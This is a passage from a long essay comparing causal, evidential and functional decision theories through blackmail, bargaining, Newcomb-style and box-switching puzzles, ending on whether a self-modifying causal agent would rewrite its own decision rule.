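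Suppose the system is a causal agent and the virus is already out. It would rather the researcher had never released it, but it can't change that now. Paying costs $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million, so it pays. The researcher has the code and can work this out in advance, so he releases the virus knowing he will get his money. If he had seen in the code that the system would refuse, he would not have released the virus, and the system would have lost nothing.

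The system has the facts right. It can work out that the researcher targeted it because it is the kind of agent that pays. If it had known that he was about to steal its code, it would have paid for a way to bind itself to refuse, though it is in a worse position if he already has a copy. But once the virus is out, the system sees no benefit in being the kind of agent that refuses.

The researcher would lose $150 million himself if the virus activated, so he would have no reason to carry out an ordinary threat after the system had refused to pay. A causal agent could safely ignore such a threat from another causal agent. But by building a virus that only a payment can stop, the researcher has committed himself in advance, while the system decides only when the demand arrives.

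Soares and Fallenstein think an agent should instead be updateless, choosing a policy for whatever it might see and then following it. The researcher releases the virus only if the agent's policy is to pay, so a policy of paying costs the agent $100 million and a policy of refusing costs it nothing. An updateless agent therefore refuses, and would still refuse if it found that the virus was out. A causal agent modified to choose among policies would also refuse.

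Refusing can be expensive if the predictor makes mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a smaller case, in which a program will publish information that does $1,000,000 of damage to both blackmailer and victim unless the victim sends $1,000. Suppose that 0.09% of the time, the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay and so blackmails it. Refusers then lose $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 that payers lose. A functional agent therefore refuses, even after it has received the blackmail letter and will lose $1,000,000 by refusing. If the error rate were above 0.1%, it would pay.

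The same calculation gives a very different answer for Counterfactual Blackmail. If the damage is exactly $150 million, refusing is the better policy unless the researcher wrongly releases the virus against more than two-thirds of refusers. The argument against the causal agent is therefore strongest when the demand is large compared with the harm. When a blackmailer demands a small sum and threatens great harm, even fairly rare mistakes can make paying the better policy.

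### Splitting $10

In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer suggests how to divide $10 and a responder accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. The game is played once. I assume that offers are in whole dollars and that each player can read the other's code.

A causal responder accepts an offer of $1, because the alternative is nothing and rejecting the offer won't change what the proposer has already done. A proposer who has read the responder's code knows this, so the proposer offers $1 and keeps $9.

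One might expect the causal agent to do better as the proposer, and against another causal agent it does, since it then keeps the $9. But suppose the responder is a logical agent. It compares the policies it could adopt by asking what a causal proposer would offer on reading each one:

| Lowest offer the responder accepts | Causal proposer's offer | Responder gets | Proposer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
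| $1 | $1 | $1 | $9 |
| $5 | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| $9 | $9 | $9 | $1 |

The logical responder adopts the last policy. The causal proposer reads the responder's code and sees that it will get nothing if it offers $8 or less, so it offers $9, even if it thinks turning down $8 is foolish. Arbital concludes that the logical agent gets $9 in either role, which leaves the causal agent with $1.

This result depends heavily on the proposer being able to read the responder's code. Suppose it can't, and assigns probability s to the responder rejecting anything below $9 and probability 1 − s to the responder accepting any offer. Offering $9 leaves the proposer with $1 for certain, while offering $1 has an expected value of 9(1 − s) dollars, so it will offer $9 only if s is greater than 8/9. If s is lower, it offers $1, and a responder with the tough policy gets nothing. A more modest policy is more likely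 to succeed, because a responder who insists on $5 will get it if the proposer assigns that policy a probability above 4/9.

Both players can also overreach. If each has irrevocably committed to taking $9, neither gets anything.

The game is a simple model of any bargain between two sides who have nobody else to trade with. In Arbital's example, the only person in town selling a used car values it at $5,000, and the only buyer values it at $8,000. Any price in between leaves both better off. If the buyer knows that the seller will accept any price above $5,000, he can offer $5,001 and take $2,999 of the $3,000 gain. Arbital adds that people playing the Ultimatum Game seem to behave more like logical agents than causal ones, although they clearly don't follow either procedure.

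### A move that ruins both players

The last case adds a third move to the Prisoner's Dilemma. If either player uses it, each loses $100. Otherwise, each gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the cooperator gets nothing. The first player is a causal agent that can read the second player's code. The second player sees the first player's move before choosing its own.

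If the second player is also a causal agent, it will defect whether the first player cooperates or defects, because defecting pays $1 more in both cases. It won't use the ruinous move against a defector, because it would lose $100 instead of gaining $1. The first player can see this, so it defects, and both get $1.

A logical second player looks for the policy that will get the most out of the first player. The best one is to defect if the first player cooperates and to ruin them both if it does anything else. The first player now faces these outcomes, with its own payoff first:

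| First player's move | Against a causal second player | Against the logical player's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $0, $3 | $0, $3 |
| Defect | $1, $1 | −$100, −$100 |
| Ruin | −$100, −$100 | −$100, −$100 |

The causal agent reads the policy, believes it and cooperates, since getting nothing is better than losing $100. The second player then defects and collects $3. The second player never has to carry out the threat, although the threat works only because the second player would carry it out if the causal agent defected.

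The order of moves matters here. Suppose the causal agent moves second, and a logical first player plans to ruin them both unless the causal agent's code shows that it will cooperate. The first player has already moved when the causal agent chooses, so if the first player has cooperated, the causal agent does best by defecting. A first player that reads its code can see that the threat won't work. Treating earlier moves as fixed can therefore protect a causal agent from a threat. It can also expose the agent to one, when the other side can make the punishment depend on the act itself, as the virus does.

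### Why the causal agent gives way

In all four cases, the causal agent treats the other party's decision like the contents of Newcomb's boxes. As Soares explains in *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, the agent assumes that the decision will change only if its own act causes the change.

Taking the other party's policy as given works well when that policy really is fixed. A proposer facing someone who will reject $8 ought to offer $9 if it wants to leave with anything. But the causal agent reasons the same way when the other party has chosen its policy by studying the causal agent. It treats the $1 offer as fixed and accepts it, even though the proposer offered $1 only because it saw from the agent's code that the agent would accept. A logical opponent looks for the policy that will get the response it most wants from the causal agent, while the causal agent only adapts to the policy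 it faces.

Yudkowsky and Soares blame the causal agent's habit of weighing outcomes it believes can't happen, which was also the objection to its defecting against a copy. In Counterfactual Blackmail, that outcome is the one in which it refuses and the virus is out anyway. A causal theorist can reply that the agent is working out what refusing would cause in its current situation, which is a loss of $150 million, and not forecasting whether it will refuse.

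Arbital points out that, on the causal view, rational agents shouldn't want a reputation for being rational. They do better if others believe they follow some other rule, so they should act as if they do whenever someone is watching. Supporters of logical decision theory think this counts heavily against the causal view. But Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, describes it as standard lore among decision theorists that being irrational is sometimes an advantage.

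### Whether reputation and signals can protect a causal agent

One reply is that real people rarely deal with each other only once and in secret. The driver may tell other drivers if the traveller cheats her. Paying her then protects the traveller's reputation, and a causal agent will pay if it expects the damage to its reputation to cost more than $1,000. It may also refuse a blackmailer to discourage the next one, or turn down an offer of $1 so that people offer it more in future.

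Reputation probably explains why the problem is less visible in ordinary life. But a causal agent keeps a promise only when it expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it, and someone who can read the agent can check whether that is the case. If nobody will hear about this particular ride, the traveller's record of paying other drivers doesn't help him, because the driver can see that he paid them for the sake of his reputation. Central banks face a version of this difficulty. Arbital notes that a rescue today leads people to expect more rescues later, but the official who approves it may have retired by then.

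Repeated play does not always lead causal agents to cooperate. If two causal agents know that they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly 100 times, they will both defect in the last round, because there are no later rounds for their choices to affect. Each can foresee this, so neither has any reason to cooperate in the 99th round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Causal agents can do better if they don't know when the game will end, but a logical opponent can then set terms that give it most of the benefit. In Arbital's example, the opponent cooperates in two rounds out of three as long as the causal agent cooperates in all of them, but if the causal agent ever defects, the opponent defects from then on. The causal agent gets 2 + 2 + 0 = $4 every three rounds and the opponent gets $7, whereas each would get $3 if both always defected. The causal agent therefore accepts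 these terms, provided it expects the game to last long enough.

Another reply is that an ideal causal agent would control its facial expression like any other act. The driver acts on what she sees, and the traveller's expression comes before her decision, so an ideal causal agent in his place would look honest, get the ride and keep the $1,000.

Arbital answers that most of us don't have this much control over our expressions, and that a theory of rational choice should be able to advise people who don't. Also, if all travellers could look honest at will, drivers who knew this would stop treating an honest face as evidence, and the traveller would still be stuck in the desert.

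In *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, Soares argues that people give away information like this all the time, through their posture, speech rhythm and brief expressions they can't suppress. In his example, a job candidate who comes across as confident gets the job, worth $100,000, however she then behaves. If she comes across as shy, she doesn't get it, and if she also tries to act boldly, the interviewer laughs at her, which is as bad as losing $10. Candidates look confident if they know they will be bold and shy if they know they will be timid.

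Once the interview has started, a causal candidate reasons that the interviewer has already formed an impression of her. Her behaviour makes no difference if that impression is good, and being timid saves her $10 if it is bad. So she is timid, and because she knew she would be, she came in looking shy. She misses out on $100,000 to avoid risking $10, but would have got the job if she had committed beforehand to being bold.

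The example is artificial, since real candidates can recover from a poor first impression. Soares says that people generally cope well in such situations, partly because they care about honour and fairness for their own sake. The risk he describes is for an agent without those feelings. A program whose code others can read has even less control over the signals it gives than the candidate does, because they can see the procedure that will make its choice, and it can change what they see only by changing what it will do.

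Schwarz thinks that feelings like honour and pride are the right solution and require no new decision theory. A causal agent with enough pride would rather suffer along with a blackmailer than pay, so blackmailers who know this will leave it alone. If someone cares as much about her twin's prison sentence as about her own, cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma is her best choice. Schwarz says that if he were designing an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would build a causal agent that cares what happens to others.

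This would work in all four cases, but the feelings have to be strong enough for the stakes. The traveller must dislike breaking his word enough to pay more than $1,000 to avoid it. The victim of Counterfactual Blackmail must value pride at more than $50 million, the difference between the demand and the damage. Even then, a blackmailer who can do more damage may still find a threat worthwhile. An agent that refuses as a matter of policy doesn't need its preferences adjusted for each new threat.

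Schwarz accepts that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes, in a world like ours, if they followed functional decision theory, but he still thinks its advice is wrong. Suppose a man can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and is certain he will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would deter nobody. Yudkowsky and Soares would have him refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies that this man is already being blackmailed and should pay the dollar.

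## The view that the losses do not count against causal reasoning

Schwarz judges the blackmailed man by the choice he faces, in which paying a dollar saves him from ruin. Defenders of causal decision theory have treated Newcomb's problem the same way for more than forty years. They accept that causal agents end up poorer than others when someone predicts their choices, but deny that this shows the agents chose wrongly. Some add that the theory, properly stated, avoids many of the losses its critics describe.

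### Rachel and Irene

One-boxers ask two-boxers why, if they're so smart, they aren't rich. Lewis, a two-boxer, replies in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that "the riches were reserved for the irrational." He argues that two-boxers never had any choice about whether to have a million, because the opaque box was already empty when they chose. They got $1,000, which was the most they could get.

Arbital quotes a fuller version of this answer from *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), by the philosopher James Joyce. A psychologist offers Rachel and Irene $1,000 each, after putting $1,000,000 in the account of anyone likely to refuse. Irene refuses and Rachel accepts. The psychologist foresaw both decisions, so the two women were choosing between different amounts:

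| | If she refuses | If she accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Irene | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Rachel | $0 | $1,000 |

Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were the type who refuses the $1,000. Rachel admits that she does, since she would then be rich. But Joyce says Rachel is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice." Rachel took all the money available to her, whereas Irene could have had $1,000 more.

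In *Decision and foreknowledge*, J. Dmitri Gallow attributes the wide appeal of one-boxing to a mistake. People control what they have reason to believe about the money, and they confuse this with control over the money itself. In his example, two boxes have identical contents. A perfect predictor put $100 in each if she expected you to take the left one, and $10 in each if she expected you to take the right one. An evidential agent would pay up to $90 for the left box. But anyone who could see inside would consider the payment a waste, because the right box holds just as much.

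He makes the point more sharply in *Escaping the Cycle*, with a small Newcomb's problem in which an evidential agent chooses on behalf of an orphan called Oliver. One box always holds $10 more than the other. The boxes hold $110 and $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take the poorer box, and $10 and $0 otherwise. The predictor is right 90% of the time, so the agent values the poorer box at $90 and the richer one at $20. Oliver has looked inside and begs for the richer box, as he would whatever he saw. The organisers then offer to let him reveal the contents, and say they will take $60 from him if the agent won't listen. The agent knows that it would take the richer box if it listened, so it values listening at $20. If it refuses, it will take the poorer box and Oliver will lose $60, so it values refusing at $90 − $60 = $30. It therefore refuses.

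Gallow doesn't think a rational agent would behave like this, and the behavior does look perverse. An evidentialist can still point out that over many repetitions, the Olivers whose agents refuse to listen average $30 and the others average $20. So the example makes the causal view more attractive, but it doesn't remove the original complaint about who ends up richer.

### Which agents face the same choice?

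Schwarz discusses the complaint in a post also called *Why ain'cha rich?* He imagines hosting a dinner at which causal decision theorists choose from a five-star menu while evidential decision theorists choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal theorists eat better, but nobody would take this as evidence for their theory. Payoffs show which agents chose well only if the agents faced the same choice.

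It is difficult to decide what counts as the same choice. Schwarz groups agents by everything relevant that they can't affect, including what is in the opaque box. Within each of his groups, two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), groups agents by what they know when they choose, and in his groups one-boxers do far better. Supporters of functional decision theory use a still broader grouping. When both boxes are transparent, they compare agents who see a million dollars with agents who see an empty box, and their own agents do better than everyone else's.

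Schwarz also uses a baseball example, from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, in which causal agents make more money than evidential ones. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win. An evidential agent always bets on the Red Sox, because if told it will win, it prefers winning $2 to $1, and if told it will lose, it prefers losing $1 to $2. It loses 70 cents a game on average, while a causal agent bets on the Yankees and gains 70 cents.

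Ahmed replies that the evidential agent's loss isn't foreseeable in the relevant sense. Once the agent knows that its bet will win, the Red Sox bet has the better expected return. Schwarz objects that this amounts to judging a decision theory by the agent's conditional expectations at the moment of choice, which is the evidential rule. He admits that he can't justify his own grouping without assuming the causal view, and concludes that arguments of this kind always beg the question.

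Lewis had reached a similar verdict by a different argument. He wanted to show that a predictor could make any kind of rationality unprofitable, so that both sides would have to agree that wealth doesn't show who is rational. He tried to construct a predictor who leaves a million for people who make whichever choice the evidential rule calls irrational, but he found that this is impossible. If the agent believes that a choice comes with a million, then that choice is good news, and the evidential rule recommends it. A predictor can therefore leave evidential agents poor only by surprising them, whereas it can leave causal agents poor even when they know what to expect. Lewis regretfully called the result a standoff, because one-boxers can consistently treat their wealth as proof that they are right and two-boxers can consistently deny that it is.

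Agreeing on a measure of success may not settle the dispute. Sjölander complains that authors often declare one theory better than another without saying what they are measuring. His own measure is the average payoff in a population that all follows one theory. On that measure, he proves that causal decision theory does at least as well as the evidential theory if agents have correct beliefs and their theory affects their payoffs only through what they do. Newcomb's problem violates the second condition, because changing someone's theory can also change the prediction. A two-boxer can accept all this. Schwarz agrees that before the prediction is made, anyone who could choose how to reason should choose to become a one-boxer, but Rachel chooses after it is made.

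### Whether Newcomb's problem is fair

Lewis's remark about the irrational suggests that the predictor is biased against people who reason well. Arbital tests this with a standard of fairness. A problem is fair if it rewards agents for what they do, or would do, and ignores why they do it. Someone who goes around hitting causal agents with a sledgehammer, whatever they choose, fails the test. Newcomb's predictor passes, because it fills the box for anyone it expects to one-box, even someone who always picks the first option in the alphabet. (The usual early version had an exception. The predictor also left the box empty for anyone it expected to decide by tossing a coin.)

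This point seems correct but limited, and it weakens the comparison with Schwarz's dinner, where the menu depends on which theory a guest has endorsed. Rachel is poor because the psychologist expected her to take the $1,000, and she would be just as poor if she had taken it out of habit or greed.

But Rachel claims only that she and Irene had different amounts to choose from, which is true even if the psychologist treated everyone by the same rule. A causal theorist can also reject that standard of fairness. According to Arbital, each theory has its own idea of a fair problem. On the causal view, a problem is fair if the payoff depends only on the physical act and its effects, not on anyone's prediction of the act. Functional decision theorists also allow the payoff to depend on how the agent would behave in any situation.

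The functional theorists' class of fair problems is much wider than the causal theorists' class and includes almost all of it. For an exception, suppose someone bombed an orphanage two days ago if a logical agent's algorithm, when run today, would pick up a particular $20 bill. The bombing doesn't depend on any causal agent's algorithm. A causal agent picks up the bill and thinks a logical agent could have done the same without affecting the orphanage, so it sees nothing unfair. The logical agent thinks the problem is unfair, because only logical agents have to weigh the orphanage against $20.

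The two sides also disagree about what Rachel controls. Joyce writes that she can do nothing now to alter her type. Arbital replies that her type is the way she decides, which she is working out while she thinks about the money. On this view, if she controls her act, she also controls the kind of decision she makes. A causal theorist can agree that her deliberation determines what she will do and still deny that it determines what the psychologist did last Friday. The test of fairness does not resolve that question.

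Neal disagrees with those who say Newcomb's problem could never happen. If he is right, two-boxers have to defend their choice as advice for a situation that someone could really create.

### When the agent could have walked away

Rachel and the victim of Counterfactual Blackmail have similar excuses for their losses, but the buyer in Adversarial Offer does not. Rachel can say that $1,000 was the most she was going to get whatever she did. By the time the blackmail victim decides, the virus is already out and paying is the cheapest way to stop it.

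Suppose he buys B1, as the seller expected. B1 is empty and B2 holds $3. He could have kept his dollar by declining or made $2 by buying B2, so he has taken the worst of his three options. If the seller had correctly expected an evidential buyer to decline, both boxes would have been full, and that buyer could have made $2 from either. The best option was worth $2 to both buyers and declining was worth nothing to both, so the causal buyer, unlike Rachel, can't blame his loss on having less to choose from.

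This also makes it harder to blame the loss on a problem rigged to favor other theories. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that paying people to follow another theory is not a general way to get agents to accept losses they could have declined.

A defender can answer that the evidential buyer also made a mistake, since he walked away from two profitable boxes, and that the causal buyer chose well given the beliefs he held before deciding. But those beliefs change when he decides, because settling on B1 gives him good reason to think B1 is empty. Several philosophers have concluded that a causal agent should use the beliefs it will have once it has decided, not the ones it started with.

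### Ratifiable choices and stable indecision

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, credits the idea of ratifiability to Richard Jeffrey, who introduced it in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent expects to make it. Two-boxing in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable, because an agent that expects to take both boxes thinks the opaque one is probably empty and would rather have $1,000 than nothing. One-boxing is not, because an agent that expects to one-box thinks the million is probably there and sees that it could get $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

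Sometimes every option looks worse than another once you settle on it, as in a case from Schwarz's *Back to ratificationism?*. You may open either a black box or a white one, and a near-perfect predictor has put money in both. If she expected you to choose black, she put $2 in the black box and $1,000,000 in the white one. If she expected you to choose white, she put $1 in the white box and $1,000 in the black one. Settling on either box therefore gives you strong evidence that the other contains more.

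It is unclear whether the ratifiability requirement changes causal decision theory or was always part of it. Oesterheld and Conitzer direct their argument at an "orthodox" theory that evaluates acts by the agent's beliefs before deciding. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz complains that he knows of nobody who has defended such a theory and suggests calling it "strawman CDT" instead. Gallow replied in the comments that he had heard people defend it in conversation. Gallow uses "orthodox" for the view that an act is permissible at a given time if it has the highest causal expected value at that time, which he attributes to Brad Armendt's *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. Schwarz accepts this description if the time in question is the moment of choice.

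When no choice is ratifiable, Schwarz thinks a rational agent should end up undecided. His post *CDT for reflective agents* works through an example by the philosopher Andy Egan. Pressing a button would kill all psychopaths, which you would like unless you are one yourself, and you believe that only a psychopath would press it. Suppose pressing is worth 10 to you if you aren't a psychopath and −90 if you are, and doing nothing is worth 0. As you lean towards pressing, you become more confident that you are a psychopath, so pressing looks worse. If you then lean away, pressing starts to look good again.

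The two pulls balance when you think there is a 10% chance that you will press. You then give yourself a 10% chance of being a psychopath, so pressing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, the same as doing nothing. Schwarz calls this state an equilibrium, because neither option looks better than staying in it. He suggests that some process below conscious choice then produces an act, with chances that match your leanings. Ahmed asks how you could be indifferent between two acts and still be 90% confident that you will do one of them, without giving up your agency. Schwarz isn't much troubled by this and allows that agency may be reduced in such unusual cases.

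Gallow prefers a theory whose advice doesn't depend on how likely the agent thinks it is to choose each option. But he argues in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* that no plausible theory of this kind can satisfy the statistician Leonard Savage's sure thing principle. The principle is roughly that if one act is better than another whether or not some event happens, then it is better overall.

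### The undecided buyer

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz applies his version of causal decision theory to Adversarial Offer. No choice is ratifiable, because whichever box the buyer expects to buy, he would rather have the other, and if he expects to decline, he thinks the seller has probably filled both boxes, so he would rather buy one. He should therefore be undecided, and what happens next depends on how much the seller can foresee.

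First suppose the seller can't tell how the buyer's indecision will end. If he leans equally towards B1 and B2, each box has a 50% chance of holding $3, whichever he buys. The box is worth $1.50 to him and costs $1, so he makes 50 cents on average. He has no reason to pay the 20-cent fee on Monday, and he does better than an evidential buyer, who buys neither box and gets nothing.

If she can predict which box he will end up with, his indecision no longer helps him. That box will be empty 75% of the time, so he expects to lose 25 cents by remaining undecided. But because he doesn't know which box that will be, he still gives each a 50% chance of being full, and so expects that he would gain 50 cents by deciding on B1 or B2. He has no stable state, because being undecided looks worse than deciding, and each decision looks bad once he has made it.

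Schwarz isn't sure what to recommend in such cases. Perhaps every option is irrational, or the theory recommends nothing, or it needs a backup rule for choosing among unstable options. He finds it intuitive that declining is better than buying, and sees no appeal in the idea that buying is right. That is enough for his claim that the theory never *permits* the buyer to lose money. But a theory that recommends nothing doesn't protect the buyer from losing money, and a program still has to do something in such cases. A seller who can run the program's code will know what it will do, unless the program can use randomness that she can't predict.

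Insisting on ratifiable choices can also lead to losses when one exists. Schwarz imagines an agent choosing between Aleppo, Damascus and Homs. If the god Dionysos expects the agent to go to Aleppo or Damascus, he will wait in that city and make a visit there slightly unpleasant, a loss of 1. But if he expects the agent to go to Homs, he will release a gas that kills everyone in Aleppo and Damascus, a loss of 25 for an agent there. In Homs, a second god will torture the agent, a loss of at least 10.

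Going to Homs is the only ratifiable choice, because an agent that expects to go there also expects the gas, and would rather be tortured than die. Most of us would say that the agent should go to Aleppo or Damascus and put up with Dionysos. Schwarz notes that someone could defend going to Homs the way two-boxers defend taking both boxes, by arguing that the gas is already prepared and the agent can only make the best of it. He also considers allowing the agent to make an unratifiable choice, but leaves the question open.

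### Psycho Insurance

Ahmed's book ends with a two-stage problem that he calls a Dutch book against causal decision theory. Schwarz examines it in *A dutch book against CDT?* First, you choose whether to press a button. Pressing costs you $1 if a predictor expected you to press, and earns you $1 if she didn't. Then, before you learn the result, you can bet that her prediction was right. The bet pays 50 cents if it was and costs $1.50 if it wasn't. You are highly confident that she is accurate. The four possible plans have these results:

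| | Predictor expected you to press | Predictor expected you not to press |
|---|---|---|
| Press, then bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Press, then don't bet | −$1.00 | $1.00 |
| Don't press, then bet | −$1.50 | $0.50 |
| Don't press, then don't bet | $0 | $0 |

Since you trust the predictor, you will take the bet at the second stage whatever you did at the first. If you press, you are therefore certain to lose 50 cents. If q is your probability that she predicted you would press, not pressing is worth 0.50 − 2q dollars. This is below −$0.50 whenever q is more than a half, so Ahmed concludes that a causal agent with such beliefs will press, bet and lose 50 cents, although it could have done neither and lost nothing.

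Schwarz asks when you are supposed to have these beliefs. If q is 0.7 when you start to deliberate, it shouldn't stay there, because what you think she predicted depends on what you now expect to do. He finds three states in which you could apparently settle:

- You decide to press. You expect to lose 50 cents, and you think that not pressing would have cost you $1.50.
- You decide not to press. You expect to gain 50 cents, and you think that pressing would have lost you 50 cents.
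- You are evenly undecided. You expect to break even, and you think that deciding either way would lose you 50 cents on average.

Schwarz thinks a rational agent should settle in the best stable state available. Such an agent would decide not to press, take the bet and collect 50 cents, which Ahmed also considers the correct solution. A more permissive version of causal decision theory accepts any stable state, including the first, and so appears to allow the certain loss. Schwarz considers this a reason to prefer his own version.

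Schwarz adds that even the permissive version may avoid the loss. Suppose you have decided to press and are confident that the predictor foresaw it. If you hadn't pressed, the prediction would have been wrong. If you would have known this, you would have turned down the bet and ended with $0, which is better than losing 50 cents, so the decision to press isn't stable. Schwarz compares this to a two-boxer who asks whether, if she had taken only the opaque box, she would have expected to find a million or known that the box was empty. He thinks the second answer is defensible but not obvious.

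His preference for the best stable state works well here, but the case alone is not enough to justify it. An agent that already expects to press believes that the prediction is fixed and that pressing is its better option, so the causal rule gives it no reason to move to the state worth 50 cents. To prefer that state, it has to compare how well it could expect to do given that it settled in each stable state. This is very close to evidential reasoning, though restricted to stable states. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is the only stable state, so his theory still disagrees with evidential decision theory where causal theorists most want it to.

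### Paying $60 to switch boxes

Gallow's problem in *Escaping the Cycle* is harder for these theories. An agent must choose one of three boxes, which a predictor who is right 80% of the time has filled based on which box she expected the agent to choose. If the amount in the chosen box is negative, the agent must pay it.

| Predictor expected | Box A | Box B | Box C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $100 | −$100 |
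| B | −$100 | $0 | $100 |
| C | $100 | −$100 | $0 |

After choosing a box, the agent can pay $60 to swap it for the next one (A for B, B for C or C for A). It knows about this offer from the start. Schwarz calls a version of this problem Utility Cycle With Switching.

Suppose the agent has picked A. If it expects to keep A, B probably holds $100. If it expects to switch to B, B probably holds nothing and A probably holds a bill for $100. Allowing for the predictor's mistakes, B is worth $70 more than A in both cases, so the agent pays the $60 to switch. The same reasoning applies if it started with B or C. The contents of the boxes it ends up with average out to zero, so it loses an average of $60 each time it plays, and against a perfect predictor the loss is certain. An evidential agent keeps its first box and breaks even.

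Requiring the choice to be ratifiable doesn't help, because switching is ratifiable. It looks better than staying whether the agent expects to switch or stay. Gallow rejects the orthodox theory, but he still accepts that when there are only two options, the agent must choose one that looks better whichever option the agent expects to take. He thinks nearly every kind of causal theorist agrees.

He also denies that the agent can excuse itself as Rachel does. If it pays $60 and ends up with box B, it could have picked B at the start and kept it, and would have been $60 richer whatever the predictor had done. An agent indifferent between the boxes would never pay to switch, so it would do better in the same surroundings.

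Schwarz disagrees. Suppose the predictor foresees that two agents will first pick A, and that only the causal one will switch. She puts nothing in A for the evidential agent and a bill for $100 in A for the causal agent. When the offer to switch comes, the causal agent must choose between the bill and an empty box, while the evidential agent chooses between an empty box and $100. Schwarz thinks the setup is stacked against causal agents, as in Newcomb's problem but less openly. Yet he concedes that their options are no worse at the start, when the three boxes hold the same three amounts for everyone, though in a different order. Rachel could never have got the million, but the causal agent here could have avoided the $60 fee by keeping its first box.

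Gallow accepts the loss but denies that it shows irrationality. In a tragedy of the commons, people who each act sensibly can ruin a resource they share. He thinks the earlier and later selves of one agent are in a similar position if the earlier self can't bind the later one. Each makes a rational choice, and the result is bad for both. Schwarz replies that such tragedies don't happen among people who care only about the total good of the group, and that this agent cares only about its total winnings at both stages. This reply is strong because nothing in the problem gives the two selves different interests. Gallow also acknowledges that anyone who accepts his defence has to be much more careful about using a series of losing trades to show that some other theory is irrational.

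Schwarz finds this case more puzzling than the version of Adversarial Offer with an opt-out fee. It seems reasonable to pay 20 cents to stop yourself from foolishly buying a box tomorrow, but it is odd to pay $60 to replace a box you chose from three that looked exactly alike.

### Using several sets of probabilities

Another repair, suggested by Oesterheld and Conitzer, gives the buyer several sets of probabilities but keeps the orthodox standard for a ratifiable choice. Suppose one set gives B1 a 25% chance of being full and B2 a 75% chance, and another reverses these chances. If he judges each box by the set that makes it look worst, either box loses 25 cents on average, so he declines both. If he foresees this on Monday, he won't pay the opt-out fee either. He would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, which is the choice causal theorists care about most, and the repair doesn't require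 him to be indecisive.

Extending the same rule to the other two problems gives worse results. In Psycho Insurance, the agent knows that pressing and then betting loses exactly 50 cents. Betting without pressing loses more than that on any set in which the predictor probably expected the agent to press. If the agent holds even one such set and expects to bet either way, its caution leads it to press and accept the certain loss.

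In Gallow's problem, switching boxes is worth $10 more than staying on every set of probabilities that fits the predictor's known accuracy. If the agent has no idea whether it will switch, the lowest expected payoff is −$70 for keeping its box and −$60 for paying to switch, so it still pays.

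## The view that a causal agent would repair itself

Gallow's agent pays $60 to swap boxes because, when it picks its first box, it can't control what it will do next. If it could, it would make itself keep that box. Parfit's traveller would also gladly bind himself to pay the driver. People find it hard to bind themselves, but a program that can rewrite its own code can change how it will decide. A causal agent that could do this might remove most of its weaknesses on its own.

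Soares and Fallenstein consider the objection to their own research that programmers need not work out the right decision theory in advance, because an intelligent system could notice that it decides badly and correct the fault. They agree that a causal agent would rewrite itself and do much better afterwards, but deny that the result would be a satisfactory decision theory.

### Before and after the copying

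In their example, an agent is going to play a single round of the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Events happen in this order:

1. The agent has a chance to rewrite its code.
2. Someone copies the agent.
3. The agent and its copy each have a chance to rewrite their own code.
4. They play the game.

At step 1 there is only one program, and any change the agent makes to its code will be copied, so what it does now causes both players' moves. If it leaves its code alone, two causal agents will play, both will defect, and it will get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, both will cooperate and it will get 2. Causal decision theory recommends the rewrite, and would recommend giving up anything up to one point for it.

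If the agent misses this chance, then at step 3 the copy is a separate program whose actions the agent can't affect. Cooperating would now leave the agent one point worse off whatever the copy does, so it refuses the change it would have given up points for at step 1. It would even sacrifice up to a point to stop someone else from making the change. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 point each.

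The agent wants the same thing at both steps, and it knew from the start that someone would copy it. The only difference is what counts as an effect of its choice. Soares and Fallenstein use the term "optimization target" for an agent's preferences together with its method of working out what would happen if it acted differently. A causal agent's target changes over time because the agent holds the past fixed, and more events are in the past at step 3 than at step 1. The agent can foresee this change, and by its standards at step 1 the change will lose it a point, so it acts to prevent it.

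To do so, it has to change both its choice and the rule by which it will judge later rewrites. If it only added an instruction to cooperate, and kept judging changes to its code causally, it would delete the instruction at step 3 to gain a point. Arbital describes a causal agent that pays $100, before the predictor in Newcomb's problem arrives, for an assistant who will threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the $1,000 behind. If it unexpectedly gets a chance to send the assistant away after the prediction, it pays another $100 to do so, even though it believes the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty. Arbital compares it to someone who pays $1 to throw a switch and $1 to throw it back, which behavioural economists would take as a sign of irrationality.

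In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz favours repairing the agent by changing its preferences, and this repair would also last. If the agent came to value its copy's points as much as its own, it would count mutual cooperation as 4, mutual defection as 2, and a lone defection as 3, since one player gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Cooperating would then be worth one point more than defecting whatever the copy did, and at step 3 the agent would not want to remove its concern for the copy.

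### The successor's rule

An agent that doesn't know exactly what lies ahead needs a more general repair. It can compare whole programs by asking what each would cause if installed now. Write m for a program. The agent then picks the m with the highest total:

Σ P(s | do(program = m)) × U(m, s)

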